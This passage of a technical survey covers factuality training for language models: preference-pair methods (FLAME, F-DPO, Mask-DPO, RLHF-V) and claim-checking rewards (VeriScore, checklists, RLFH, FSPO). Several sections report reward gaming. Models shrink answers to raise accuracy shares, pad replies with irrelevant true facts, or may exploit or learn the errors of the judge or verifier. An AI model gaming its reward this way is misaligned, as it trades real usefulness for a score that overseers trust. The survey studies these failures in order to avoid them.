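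| Model (7 billion parameters) and task | After SFT only: true / false | Pairs from Wikipedia check: true / false | Pairs from self-consistency: true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.6 / 2.9 |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 10.8 / 6.3 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 11.3 / 2.1 |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 11.8 / 6.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

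With the Wikipedia check, false claims fell in all four rows and true claims rose, though only slightly in some, so saying less can't explain the drop in false claims. With self-consistency, the biographies had fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones, and Llama 1 made more errors on medical questions than before.

The researchers used FactScore both to train the model and to produce these counts, so the model could have learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes. To check, they paid people to compare Llama 1's answers with the relevant Wikipedia articles. By these people's count, the share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical questions, so most of the gain seems to be real. Training also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 judged the trained Llama 1 model less conversational on 78% of 40 questions.

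### More accurate training answers can increase errors

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on answers written with reference documents was slightly less accurate than one trained on answers written without them. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for biographies, with and without retrieved documents. The documents raised the share of true claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained one model on each set of biographies and tested both without documents. The share of true claims was 35.7% for the model trained on the more accurate biographies and 37.9% for the other.

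DPO made the difference much larger. When the researchers used biographies written with documents as the chosen answers and biographies written without them as the rejected ones, the share of true claims fell to 23.5%, and false claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. When they instead ranked the model's own unaided biographies by FactScore, the share of true claims rose to 41.6%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the retrieved answers contain facts the model doesn't know, so training on them teaches it to state things it has no basis for. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and the share of accurate sentences also fell, from 49% to 39%. They suspect the cause is that the chosen and rejected answers were generated with different prompts. The trained model wrote more than twice as many sentences as before,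 possibly because answers written from a document tend to be more detailed and the model learned to add detail without having the document. Neither experiment separates the effect of learning to add detail from the effect of unfamiliar facts.

Both papers support using on-policy data, which is sampled from the model being trained. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, on-policy pairs raised accuracy to 78%, compared with 59% for pairs sampled from a different model. Later theoretical work supports the idea that on-policy pairs are better at suppressing a model's own errors.

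FLAME applies this lesson to a general assistant, where many requests don't need facts. The researchers first prompt a model to separate instructions that need facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. During supervised fine-tuning, they train the assistant on human answers to the creative and practical requests. For requests that need facts, they train it on answers sampled from its own pretrained version, which are less likely to contain facts it didn't learn in pretraining.

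The DPO stage uses two sets of pairs. The fine-tuned model rates its own sampled answers to every instruction by how well they follow it, which gives ordinary preference pairs. For instructions that need facts, a second scorer checks the claims in the same answers against retrieved text, and the most and least accurate answers form an additional pair. The researchers discard that pair if the two answers differ by more than half a point on the five-point instruction-following scale, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer an accurate answer that ignores the request.

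They compared FLAME with the standard procedure on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Besides biographies, they used 241 factual requests from AlpacaEval's 805 varied instructions and 141 requests from a collection called FAVA.

| Test | Standard training: true / false claims | FLAME: true / false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 24.6 / 35.0 | 25.9 / 28.5 |
| Factual AlpacaEval requests | 22.9 / 34.6 | 24.1 / 25.5 |
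| FAVA | 28.1 / 26.8 | 29.0 / 22.2 |

False claims fell by 17% to 26%, and true claims rose slightly. An automatic judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's on 51.2% of AlpacaEval instructions, so the model's ability to follow instructions didn't suffer. A model trained using only the factuality pairs won just 40.8% of comparisons. Applying the factuality pairs to every instruction, including creative ones, lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%.

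FLAME reduces the increase in false claims caused by ordinary preference training but does not eliminate it. Before any DPO, the conventionally fine-tuned model made 26.8 false claims per biography, fewer than FLAME's 28.5, although it also made fewer true ones. The pretrained model, prompted with five examples, had the highest share of true claims (53.1%), but its biographies were much less detailed.

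The model also seems to become more selective about detail. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a long answer full of errors, while the FLAME model wrote a fairly short one. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct answers about the better-known actor Ji Sung. These are single examples, but giving less detail about unfamiliar people is desirable.

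### Relabelling existing preference data

Many pairs in existing collections of ordinary preference data favour a false answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes F-DPO, which corrects these pairs and then gives extra emphasis to pairs whose answers differ clearly in accuracy.

The method starts from about 80,000 pairs in Skywork, a public dataset. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gives each answer a label $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. The prompt is strict, so even a vague or incomplete answer gets a 1. A language model also rewrites some correct answers to include two or three plausible errors. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. The final 45,000 pairs consist of 20,000 with a factual chosen answer and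 a hallucinated rejected one, 15,000 with two factual answers, and 10,000 with two hallucinated answers.

The loss subtracts a fixed amount from $m$, the gap between the two log-ratios that DPO tries to widen:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

$\Delta h$ is the rejected answer's label minus the chosen answer's. After swapping, it is 1 when only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 when the labels match. When $\Delta h=0$, the extra term vanishes and the loss is the same as DPO's, so the model still learns to prefer whichever of two hallucinated answers the original raters preferred.

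With $\Delta h=1$, the main effect is that the force pushing the two answers apart stays strong for longer. In DPO, this force is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$. In the earlier DPO example, where $\beta$ was 0.1 and $m$ was 5, the loss was 0.47 and this factor had fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. With the paper's recommended $\lambda=100$, the term inside the loss's $\sigma$ becomes $0.1\times(5-100)=-9.5$, the loss is 9.5, and the corresponding factor is above 0.999. It stays near its maximum of 1 until the gap $m$ approaches 100.

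Swapping and the margin together reduced Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 0.424 to 0.084, while ordinary DPO on the same data reduced it to 0.302. Swapping alone gave 0.280 and the margin alone 0.150, so the margin accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary DPO. This may be partly because the margin also neutralises misordered pairs. Without swapping, those pairs have $\Delta h=-1$, which adds 100 to their gap and brings their loss close to zero, so they have almost no effect on training.

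GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged these results. It rated each answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, and the researchers counted anything below 5 as a hallucination. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample of outputs, but a model trained on one judge's labels may still learn to make the errors that judge misses.

The choice of test questions also affects the results, since they came from the same dataset as the training pairs. On AlpacaEval, the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.017 to 0.030 after training. Before training, the model did unusually badly on the dataset's own questions, where the judge also rated 49% of its answers inadequate, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on the dataset's own questions for all seven models tested, but Gemma-2-2B hallucinated more after F-DPO than before any training (0.116 against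 0.098).

The paper reports neither the length of the answers nor how often the models abstained, so it is unclear whether the answers became shorter or more evasive. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with F-DPO shared slightly less wording with the reference answers. Chaduvula and colleagues take this as a sign of "more cautious, concise responses", but word overlap measures neither caution nor length.

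The judge could have rewarded evasion. In one published example, it gave 9 out of 10 for factuality to a reply that refused to help break an agency's encryption, and 1 to a reply that complied. But it also rated the trained Qwen3-8B more helpful on the dataset's own questions, up from 4.76 to 7.07, which would be surprising if the model had mostly started refusing. On AlpacaEval, the model's helpfulness score fell slightly, from 8.21 to 8.00. The Qwen2.5 model also chose the true option more often on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (58.5% of the time, compared with 50%), a gain that abstention can't produce.

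### Errors inside the chosen answer

All these methods judge whole answers, but long answers usually mix true and false sentences. An answer's probability is the product of its sentences' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over sentences $s_i$:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_i\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}$$

DPO raises this sum for the chosen answer even when some of its sentences are false, which makes those sentences more likely. It also makes true sentences in the rejected answer less likely. Mask-DPO uses a separate model, ANAH-v2, to check each sentence, then leaves the false sentences of the chosen answer and the true sentences of the rejected answer out of the sums.

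Suppose a model answers "Who was Marie Curie?" twice, in two sentences each time. One answer gets her birthplace right but the year of her first Nobel Prize wrong (the correct year is 1903). The other gets both wrong, so the first becomes the chosen answer. The log-ratios are invented values for a point partway through training.

| Answer | Sentence | Correct? | Log-ratio | In DPO's sum? | In Mask-DPO's sum? |
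|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | She was born in Warsaw. | Yes | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Chosen | She won her first Nobel Prize in 1911. | No | +3 | Yes | No |
| Rejected | She was born in Paris. | No | −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Rejected | She won her first Nobel Prize in 1921. | No | −0.5 | Yes | Yes |

With $\beta=0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ for DPO is $0.1\times(4-(-1))=0.5$, and the loss is 0.47. Most of that 0.5 comes from the false date, which is now about 20 times as likely as under the reference model. With the mask, the term is $0.1\times(1-(-1))=0.2$ and the loss is 0.60. The false date no longer counts, so the model can lower its loss only by making "Warsaw" more likely or the rejected answer's errors less likely. The mask stops this pair from reinforcing the date 1911, but it doesn't penalise the date.

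Gu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. The share of correct sentences was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after ordinary DPO and 77.5% with the mask. Most of the gain came from DPO on well-scored pairs, and the mask added 9 points. ANAH-v2, which was used in training, also graded this test. On FactScore, which played no part in the training, the share of correct claims rose much less, from 19.4% to 23.4% with DPO and 25.6% with the mask.

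On biographies, which were not in the training data, the model improved partly by making fewer claims. False claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, a loss of one true claim for every three or four false ones removed. Tian and colleagues' method, applied to the same model, kept 15.9 true claims but left 24.0 false ones.

Gu and colleagues argue that the training changed the model's internal knowledge as well as which answers it tends to give. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and used ANAH-v2 to pick the best. The trained model scored higher than the untrained one at every sample size, with 94% against 81% at 256 answers. But the score is the share of sentences that are correct, so a model that writes fewer and safer sentences would also score higher. The untrained model's best of 16 answers also beat a single answer from the trained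 model (73% against 71%). Much of the gain could therefore come from the model more often giving the kind of answer it could already produce.

### People correcting image descriptions

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct the mistakes of a model that describes images. Annotators went through about 1,400 answers and rewrote only the wrong segments, an average of 2.65 per answer. The most common mistakes were objects that weren't in the image, followed by wrong positions and wrong numbers. The corrected text became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. Because the two share most of their wording, the model can learn little from differences in style or length. The chosen answer also contains the right statement, which the model might never have produced itself.

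The loss has the form of DPO, but gives more weight to the corrected segments. Yu and colleagues replace the log-probability of each answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in\text{unchanged}}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in\text{corrected}}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The weight $\gamma$ on corrected tokens is 5. $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones, so length alone doesn't change an answer's score. In an 80-token answer with 10 corrected tokens, setting $\gamma=5$ raises those tokens' share of the total weight from 12.5% to 42% (50 of 120). Other methods for image-describing models, including *DA-DPO* (2026), weight whole pairs by difficulty, and some forms of reinforcement learning reward individual tokens.

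The starting model, Muffin, is built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. The share of answers with at least one invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2% on a benchmark that compares the objects in a description with a full list of those in the image. People who checked 146 answers for all kinds of errors found a smaller drop, from 74.7% to 55.5%.

The weighting accounts for little of that drop, and for less than the corrections do. Fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of image questions with human answers, lowered the figure to 65.1% without any corrections. Plain DPO on the corrected pairs lowered it to 57.5%, and the extra weight lowered it to 55.5%, a difference of about three answers out of 146.

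GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers as more informative than Muffin's on one benchmark (40.0 against 33.4). On another, it scored them higher for conversation but lower for detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 against 97.7). Some of the reduction in errors may therefore come from giving less detail, but the overall loss of useful content looks small.

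## Rewards from checking the claims in an answer

Developers who build preference pairs from accuracy scores usually score a fixed set of answers before training, whereas in reinforcement learning they score new answers throughout training. The model therefore gets feedback on the errors it currently makes, but it also has many more chances to produce answers that score well for the wrong reasons. If the score depends on the share of claims that are true, the easiest way to do this is to give a very short answer.

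### How verdicts become a reward

As with preference pairs, a program splits each answer into atomic claims and a verifier checks every claim against evidence. The program then combines the verdicts into one reward per answer, which an algorithm such as GRPO uses to update the model.

The checking has to be fast. VeriScore, which extracts claims, searches the web for evidence and has a language model judge each claim, originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* by running the extraction, searches and judgements in parallel.

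The simplest reward is the share of claims that are true. An answer with two safe claims, both true, scores 1.0, while an answer with 18 true claims out of 20 scores only 0.9. Suppose GRPO samples these two answers and two weaker ones with 15 and 12 true claims out of 20. The advantages are $+1.24$ for the two-claim answer, $+0.58$ for the one with 18 true claims, and $-0.41$ and $-1.40$ for the other two. The update therefore pushes the model about twice as hard towards the two-claim answer as towards the one with 18 true claims.

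Adding a claim raises the share of an answer's claims that are true only if the new claim is more likely to be true than the current share. If 90% of the claims are true, another one helps only if the model is more than 90% likely to get it right. If all of them are true, another claim can never raise the share. Chen and colleagues saw this effect in training, where the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers.

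### Rewarding detail and relevance

Rewarding the number of true claims as well as the proportion that are true creates a different problem. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that the model had few details about his work. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, so the answer was detailed and accurate but mostly irrelevant.

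Their final reward has separate terms for accuracy, detail and relevance:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu W$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one written by the model before training, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of $-1$.

The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much accuracy the model can give up for detail. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later adapted this reward and set both weights to 0.1. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $W=0$, the four answers from the example score as follows.

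| Answer | Share of claims true | $F/(T+1)$ | With the detail term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 true claims out of 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 18 out of 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| 15 out of 20 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 12 out of 20 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Chen and colleagues added the 1 in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises short answers, enough to put the answer with 18 true claims first. The detail term then puts the two-claim answer last, below an answer with eight false claims. With these weights, adding a third claim to the two-claim answer raises its expected reward if that claim is at least 60% likely to be true. For the answer with 18 true claims, the threshold for adding another is 77%.

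On six tests of long factual answers, training lowered the model's hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points. Its answers also contained 23% more true claims, so shorter answers can't explain the improvement. A language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original ones more than half the time, so the extra claims were probably not just padding.

However, Chen and colleagues used the same kind of verifier in training and testing. They trained with their fast version of VeriScore and tested with the original, which they describe as partial evidence that the model did not simply adapt to one judge. Both versions extract claims and check them against search results, so they probably share some errors. The verifier may accept a false claim that many websites repeat. When the search finds no support for an obscure but true claim, the model loses reward for including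 it and learns to leave such facts out.

### Checklists of required content

Wang and colleagues had language models write a checklist, or rubric, for each question, because neither a count of true claims nor a general preference between two answers identifies what an answer has left out. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points a good answer should cover and marked them as required or optional. A third model merged the two lists and kept at most 25 points.

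If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage score is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t\\[2ex]0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

Optional points count only if the answer covers every required point. With ten required and four optional points, an answer that misses one required point scores 0.72 even if it includes all the optional ones. An answer with all ten required points and two optional ones scores 0.9.

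The most elaborate reward they tested was $0.5G+0.4C+0.1W$. $G$ is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. $W$ again records whether a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. To compare this reward with simpler ones, they trained two small open models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to answer from. The table gives averages over four tests of factual support.

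| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers / coverage / factual sentences | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% / 0.46 / 16.0 | 21% / 0.36 / 19.4 |
| Support only ($G$) | 41% / 0.33 / 11.7 | 51% / 0.16 / 8.6 |
| Support, detail and preference | 31% / 0.42 / 19.9 | 50% / 0.22 / 8.9 |
| Support and checklist | 26% / 0.48 / 23.0 | 50% / 0.46 / 17.3 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 27% / 0.50 / 24.9 | 38% / 0.46 / 17.8 |
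| Checklist only ($C$) | 10% / 0.55 / 36.0 | 15% / 0.53 / 34.5 |

Rewarding only support made both models give shorter answers that covered less of what the questions required. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a fixed penalty for very short ones. Rewarding only coverage made the answers longer and more complete, but fully supported answers became rarer than before training.

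Part of this trade-off comes from the all-or-nothing measure of support. If each sentence independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer of 12 sentences is fully supported 78% of the time and an answer of 25 sentences only 60%. The longer answers could therefore be just as accurate sentence by sentence and still score worse. The measure also affects training, because under the combined reward a fully supported answer that covers none of the checklist scores at least 0.5, while an answer that covers all of it but contains one unsupported sentence scores at most 0.5.

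Wang and colleagues also write that multiplying support by coverage makes models worse at other tasks, but they give no figures for such a reward. Under it, one unsupported sentence cancels all credit for coverage. They do show that rewarding support alone made models worse at other tasks. In creative writing, it reduced the share of comparisons that Qwen3-4B won against a fixed competitor from 21% to 11%, whereas the combined reward raised it to 29%. They prefer the combined reward because it was the only one that improved both models' factual support and their performance on other tasks. On factual questions, though, the DeepSeek model gave many more fully supported answers, with almost the same coverage, when the preference term was left out.

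Results differed greatly between answering from a document and answering from memory, which the averages don't show. With the support-only reward, Qwen3-4B's rate of fully supported answers rose from about 44% to 81% on a test that supplies documents. On biographies written from memory, the rate fell from about 10% to under 1%, and it also ended below 1% with every other reward. Wang and colleagues describe the rates on this test as close to zero throughout and attribute this to the models not knowing the facts. This lack of knowledge explains why the rewards didn't help, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B got worse.

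The DeepSeek model's biographies did improve on this measure, most of all with the reward for support, detail and preference. One judge rated 16% of them fully supported and the other rated 41%, compared with none before training. The biographies also shrank from about 13 factual sentences to between three and five. The wide gap between the judges suggests that small differences elsewhere in these results mean little.

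### False statements in the reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer the user sees. Chen and colleagues tested two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on long factual questions. The two models' hallucination rates were on average 10 and 13 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, which answer without such reasoning. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning focused on mathematics and programming.

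Their own reward, like most rewards for reasoning models, checks claims only in the final answer. But GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage, including the reasoning tokens. If the final answer scores well, training also makes any false statements in the reasoning more likely.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain false statements they make while reasoning towards a correct answer. In their example, a model suggests that Mount Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall, retracts both statements, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". The reward reinforces the false statements along with the correct answer. Trying a wrong step and correcting it can help a model solve a mathematics problem, but is rarely necessary for recalling a fact.

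They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using GRPO, and rewarded only the final answers, not the accuracy of the reasoning. They trained each model separately on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and from QuALITY, whose questions are about particular stories and articles. For QuALITY, they first trained the models on the texts, then asked the questions without showing the texts. Even in sampled reasoning that led to a right answer, between 27% and 55% of sentences contained a false statement, depending on the model and dataset.

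From these correct answers, GPT-4.1-mini extracted false facts, which it checked against the original story or the web. It turned each fact into a multiple-choice question with the false fact as one of four options. For instance, a question might ask where Mount Everest is and offer Arizona along with three other places. The researchers put these questions to the model at eight points during training and once before it. The memorization score for a false fact $h$ is

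$$m(h)=\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T}a(M_j,h)-a(M_p,h)$$

$M_p$ is the last saved version of the model before $h$ appeared in training, and $M_T$ is the final version. $a(M_j,h)$ is 1 if version $M_j$ picks the false fact and 0 if it picks something else. The score is therefore the change in how often the model picks the false fact after training on an answer that contained it.

| Where the false fact appeared | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
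|---|---|---|
| Right answers to training questions | +5.66 points | +4.01 points |
| Right answers to questions outside training | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Wrong answers to training questions | −0.17 | −1.98 |

These are averages over the six models. Across both datasets, models picked false facts from rewarded reasoning 4.83 points more often after training, and picked false facts that received no training signal 0.17 points more often. The last row is the strongest evidence that the reward causes the increase. The false facts in that row also came from training questions, but the update made the answers containing them less likely, and the models did not memorize them.

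Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to its score. On TriviaQA, false facts that the model had taken back in its reasoning scored 3.83 on average, and the others scored 3.91. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 87% of the "retracted" labels and 91% of the others were right. These labeling errors could hide a small difference between the two groups, but probably not a large one.

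Memorization was strongest on hard questions, which fits the way GRPO calculates advantages. If only one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is $+2.65$, but if seven are correct, each gets $+0.38$. A false fact in the only correct answer to a hard question is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly as one in a correct answer to an easy question.

The researchers also tried several changes to the training. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the QuALITY scores by only about half a point. Replacing GRPO with PPO, which calculates advantages differently, gave similar scores with the same rewards. In a second pass through the questions, the models mostly retained what they had memorized in the first.

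In another version of the test, "None of the above" replaced one of the options. After training on a false fact, models chose this option 7.23 points less often on average. There was no consistent change for false facts outside training, and models chose it more often for those from wrong answers. Choosing "None of the above" means claiming that every other option is false, although Atmakuru and Goyal treat it as abstaining. A model that merely lacked the answer would answer "I don't know". "None of the above" is also sometimes wrong, since 39 of a sample of 200 original TriviaQA questions had the true answer among the other options.

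A more basic limit of the multiple-choice test is that the model only has to pick the false fact from a list, whereas in free text it would have to bring up the fact itself. Before training on these false facts, the models already picked them 61% to 80% of the time on QuALITY, compared with 25% for random choice. The model that wrote the other options had not seen the stories, which may have made some of those options easy to rule out. The rise of 5.66 points therefore shows that training strengthened errors the models were already inclined to make.

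To get closer to free text, Atmakuru and Goyal measured the probability the models assigned to each false fact when given only the original question. It rose sharply after the relevant update and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for false facts outside training. But an unlikely sentence can become several times more likely and still almost never appear, and the researchers did not measure whether the models' finished answers contained more false statements. While the models memorized false facts, their accuracy on questions outside training rose over two passes, by 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA.

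### A separate reward for each statement

If one reward for a whole answer reinforces its errors, one remedy is to reward each part separately. Gu and colleagues' sentence masks do something similar for preference pairs. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLFH (Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination), which gives each statement its own reward and has the model in training check its own statements.

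The model splits its answer into sentences and each sentence into atomic claims. It then compares each claim with passages retrieved from Wikipedia and labels it correct, hedged but correct, vague, hedged and wrong, or wrong. "Vague" means that the passages don't show whether the claim is correct. The model also rates from 1 to 5 how much the claim helps to answer the question. The program converts the label into a number $f$ and the rating into a number $g$, and gives the claim a reward of $f\cdot|g|$ at its last token. Errors in important claims are therefore penalized more than errors in minor ones.

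For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, $f$ was 0.2 for a correct claim, 0.1 for a hedged correct one, $-1.8$ for a vague one, $-2.0$ for a hedged wrong one and $-2.2$ for a wrong one. With these numbers alone, a claim would have to be 92% likely to be true before it was worth making. Each sentence therefore also earns a reward for being informative:

$$r_{\text{info}}=1.2\,\log\!\Big(1+\max\big(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum_i g_i\big)\Big)$$

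The sum includes every claim in the sentence, true or false. A sentence with a single claim that fully answers the question has $g=1.2$ and receives 0.95 for informativeness. If the claim is true, the reward rises by another 0.24, and if it is false, the reward falls by 2.64. The sentence is therefore worth writing if the claim is at least 59% likely to be true. A second claim of the same importance must be at least 74% likely to be true to be worth adding, because the logarithm grows more slowly as the sum increases.

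The reward also encourages hedging. Adding "possibly" to a claim lowers $f$ by 0.1 if the claim is true and raises it by 0.2 if the claim is false, so hedging raises the expected value of $f$ whenever the claim is less than two thirds likely to be true. That could make a model's wording more informative, provided the judge recognises hedges. However, the published prompt for this step offers only the labels "Correct", "Vague" and "Wrong", and its worked example marks a claim containing "likely" as correct, so it is unclear how well the model learned when to hedge.

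The researchers trained two models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. They tested the models on other HotpotQA questions, on questions from the SQuADv2 dataset, and on biographies. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, counted the true and false claims in each answer.

| Model and test | True claims, before and after | False claims, before and after | Questions answered, before and after |
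|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 99% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuADv2 | 22.8 → 21.2 | 6.0 → 5.3 | 98% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 84% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 9.1 → 7.3 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 93% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SQuADv2 | 21.1 → 17.3 | 4.8 → 3.6 | 97% → 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biographies | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 73% → 59% |

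Llama lost few true claims on two of the tests, and on HotpotQA it made more true claims and fewer false ones. Qwen became more cautious on every test. In its biographies, it made a third fewer false claims, but also made fewer true ones and answered far fewer of the requests.

The researchers tested whether it matters where the reward goes by attaching the verdicts to the whole answer, to each sentence or to each claim, while keeping the method otherwise the same. For Llama, the average share of true claims rose from 63.9% before training to 64.7% with whole-answer rewards, 66.9% with sentence rewards and 68.6% with claim rewards. For Qwen, it rose from 63.8% to 65.1%, 65.5% and 66.8%, respectively. Finer rewards increased the share more for both models, but part of Qwen's gain came from saying less, since its biographies also contained fewer true claims as the rewards became finer.

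When the verifier misjudges a claim, that claim gets the wrong reward. If the retrieved passages don't mention a true claim, its $f$ is $-1.8$, almost as bad as for a false one. The model therefore learns to avoid facts that Wikipedia covers poorly or that the search fails to find. When the model judges its own claims, it may also accept its mistakes and be rewarded for repeating them, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

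The number of true claims in a model's answers depends heavily on which model judges them. When a different model judged Llama's claims, the number of true claims per biography fell from 17.6 to 6.8 with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and to 5.7 with DeepSeek-V2-Lite. When Llama judged its own claims, the number was 17.3. The average share of true claims was also highest when Llama judged itself, at 68.6%, but this was only slightly above the 67.5% achieved with a frozen copy of Llama as the judge. For Qwen, a frozen copy did exactly as well as the model in training.

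### Rewards for each step of the reasoning

While RLFH checks the text of an answer, FSPO (Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization) checks the reasoning that leads to it. Li and Ng developed FSPO in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (2025) after examining 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not. They traced most of DeepSeek-R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning.

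FSPO uses questions that come with evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia. A language model compares each sentence $z_j$ of the reasoning with the evidence and gives it a score $v_j$ of $+1$ if the evidence supports it, $-1$ if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence does neither. The reward for the whole output is 1 for a correct final answer, or 0 for a wrong one, plus the average of the sentence scores:

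$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j$$

GRPO uses these rewards to calculate an advantage $A$ for each output. FSPO then gives a sentence $+|A|$ if the evidence supports it and $-|A|$ if the evidence contradicts it. Neutral sentences keep $A$.

Suppose the model writes four outputs to a question, each with four sentences of reasoning. The invented verdicts give these advantages:

| Output | Final answer | Sentences supported / neutral / contradicted | Reward | Advantage of supported / neutral / contradicted sentences |
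|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 4 / 0 / 0 | 2.00 | +1.33 / – / – |
| B | Right | 2 / 1 / 1 | 1.25 | +0.57 / +0.57 / −0.57 |
| C | Wrong | 1 / 2 / 1 | 0.00 | +0.69 / −0.69 / −0.69 |
| D | Wrong | 1 / 0 / 3 | −0.50 | +1.20 / – / −1.20 |

Ordinary GRPO would reinforce the contradicted sentence in output B along with the right answer, which is how the models in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments memorized false facts. FSPO makes that sentence less likely. But the size of the adjustment still depends on the whole output, so the one supported sentence in output D gets an adjustment twice as large as the supported sentences in output B do, even though D is the worst of the four outputs.

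A verifier error can do more damage here than in a simple average. If the verifier wrongly marks a true sentence as contradicted by the evidence, it lowers the reward for the whole output and reverses the direction of training for every token in that sentence. False statements that the evidence doesn't cover count as neutral, so a correct final answer can still reinforce them. RLFH instead penalises claims that the evidence doesn't cover, even when they are true.

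The average in FSPO's reward also has the same flaw as rewarding the share of true claims. One supported sentence earns as much as ten, so the model can raise its score by reasoning less. The reward for a correct answer limits this when a question needs several steps, but limits it less when a question needs only a single fact.

Li and Ng also present FSPO as a solution when a model gives a wrong answer such high probability that it never samples another and never receives a reward. Scores for individual sentences help when the outputs differ in their reasoning. But if all the outputs are identical, every advantage is zero, and changing its sign has no effect.

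They report that FSPO reduced hallucinations and improved mathematical reasoning in 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also argue that rewards for final answers need to be combined with factual checks on the reasoning. They attribute hallucination in reasoning models to the models' failure to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

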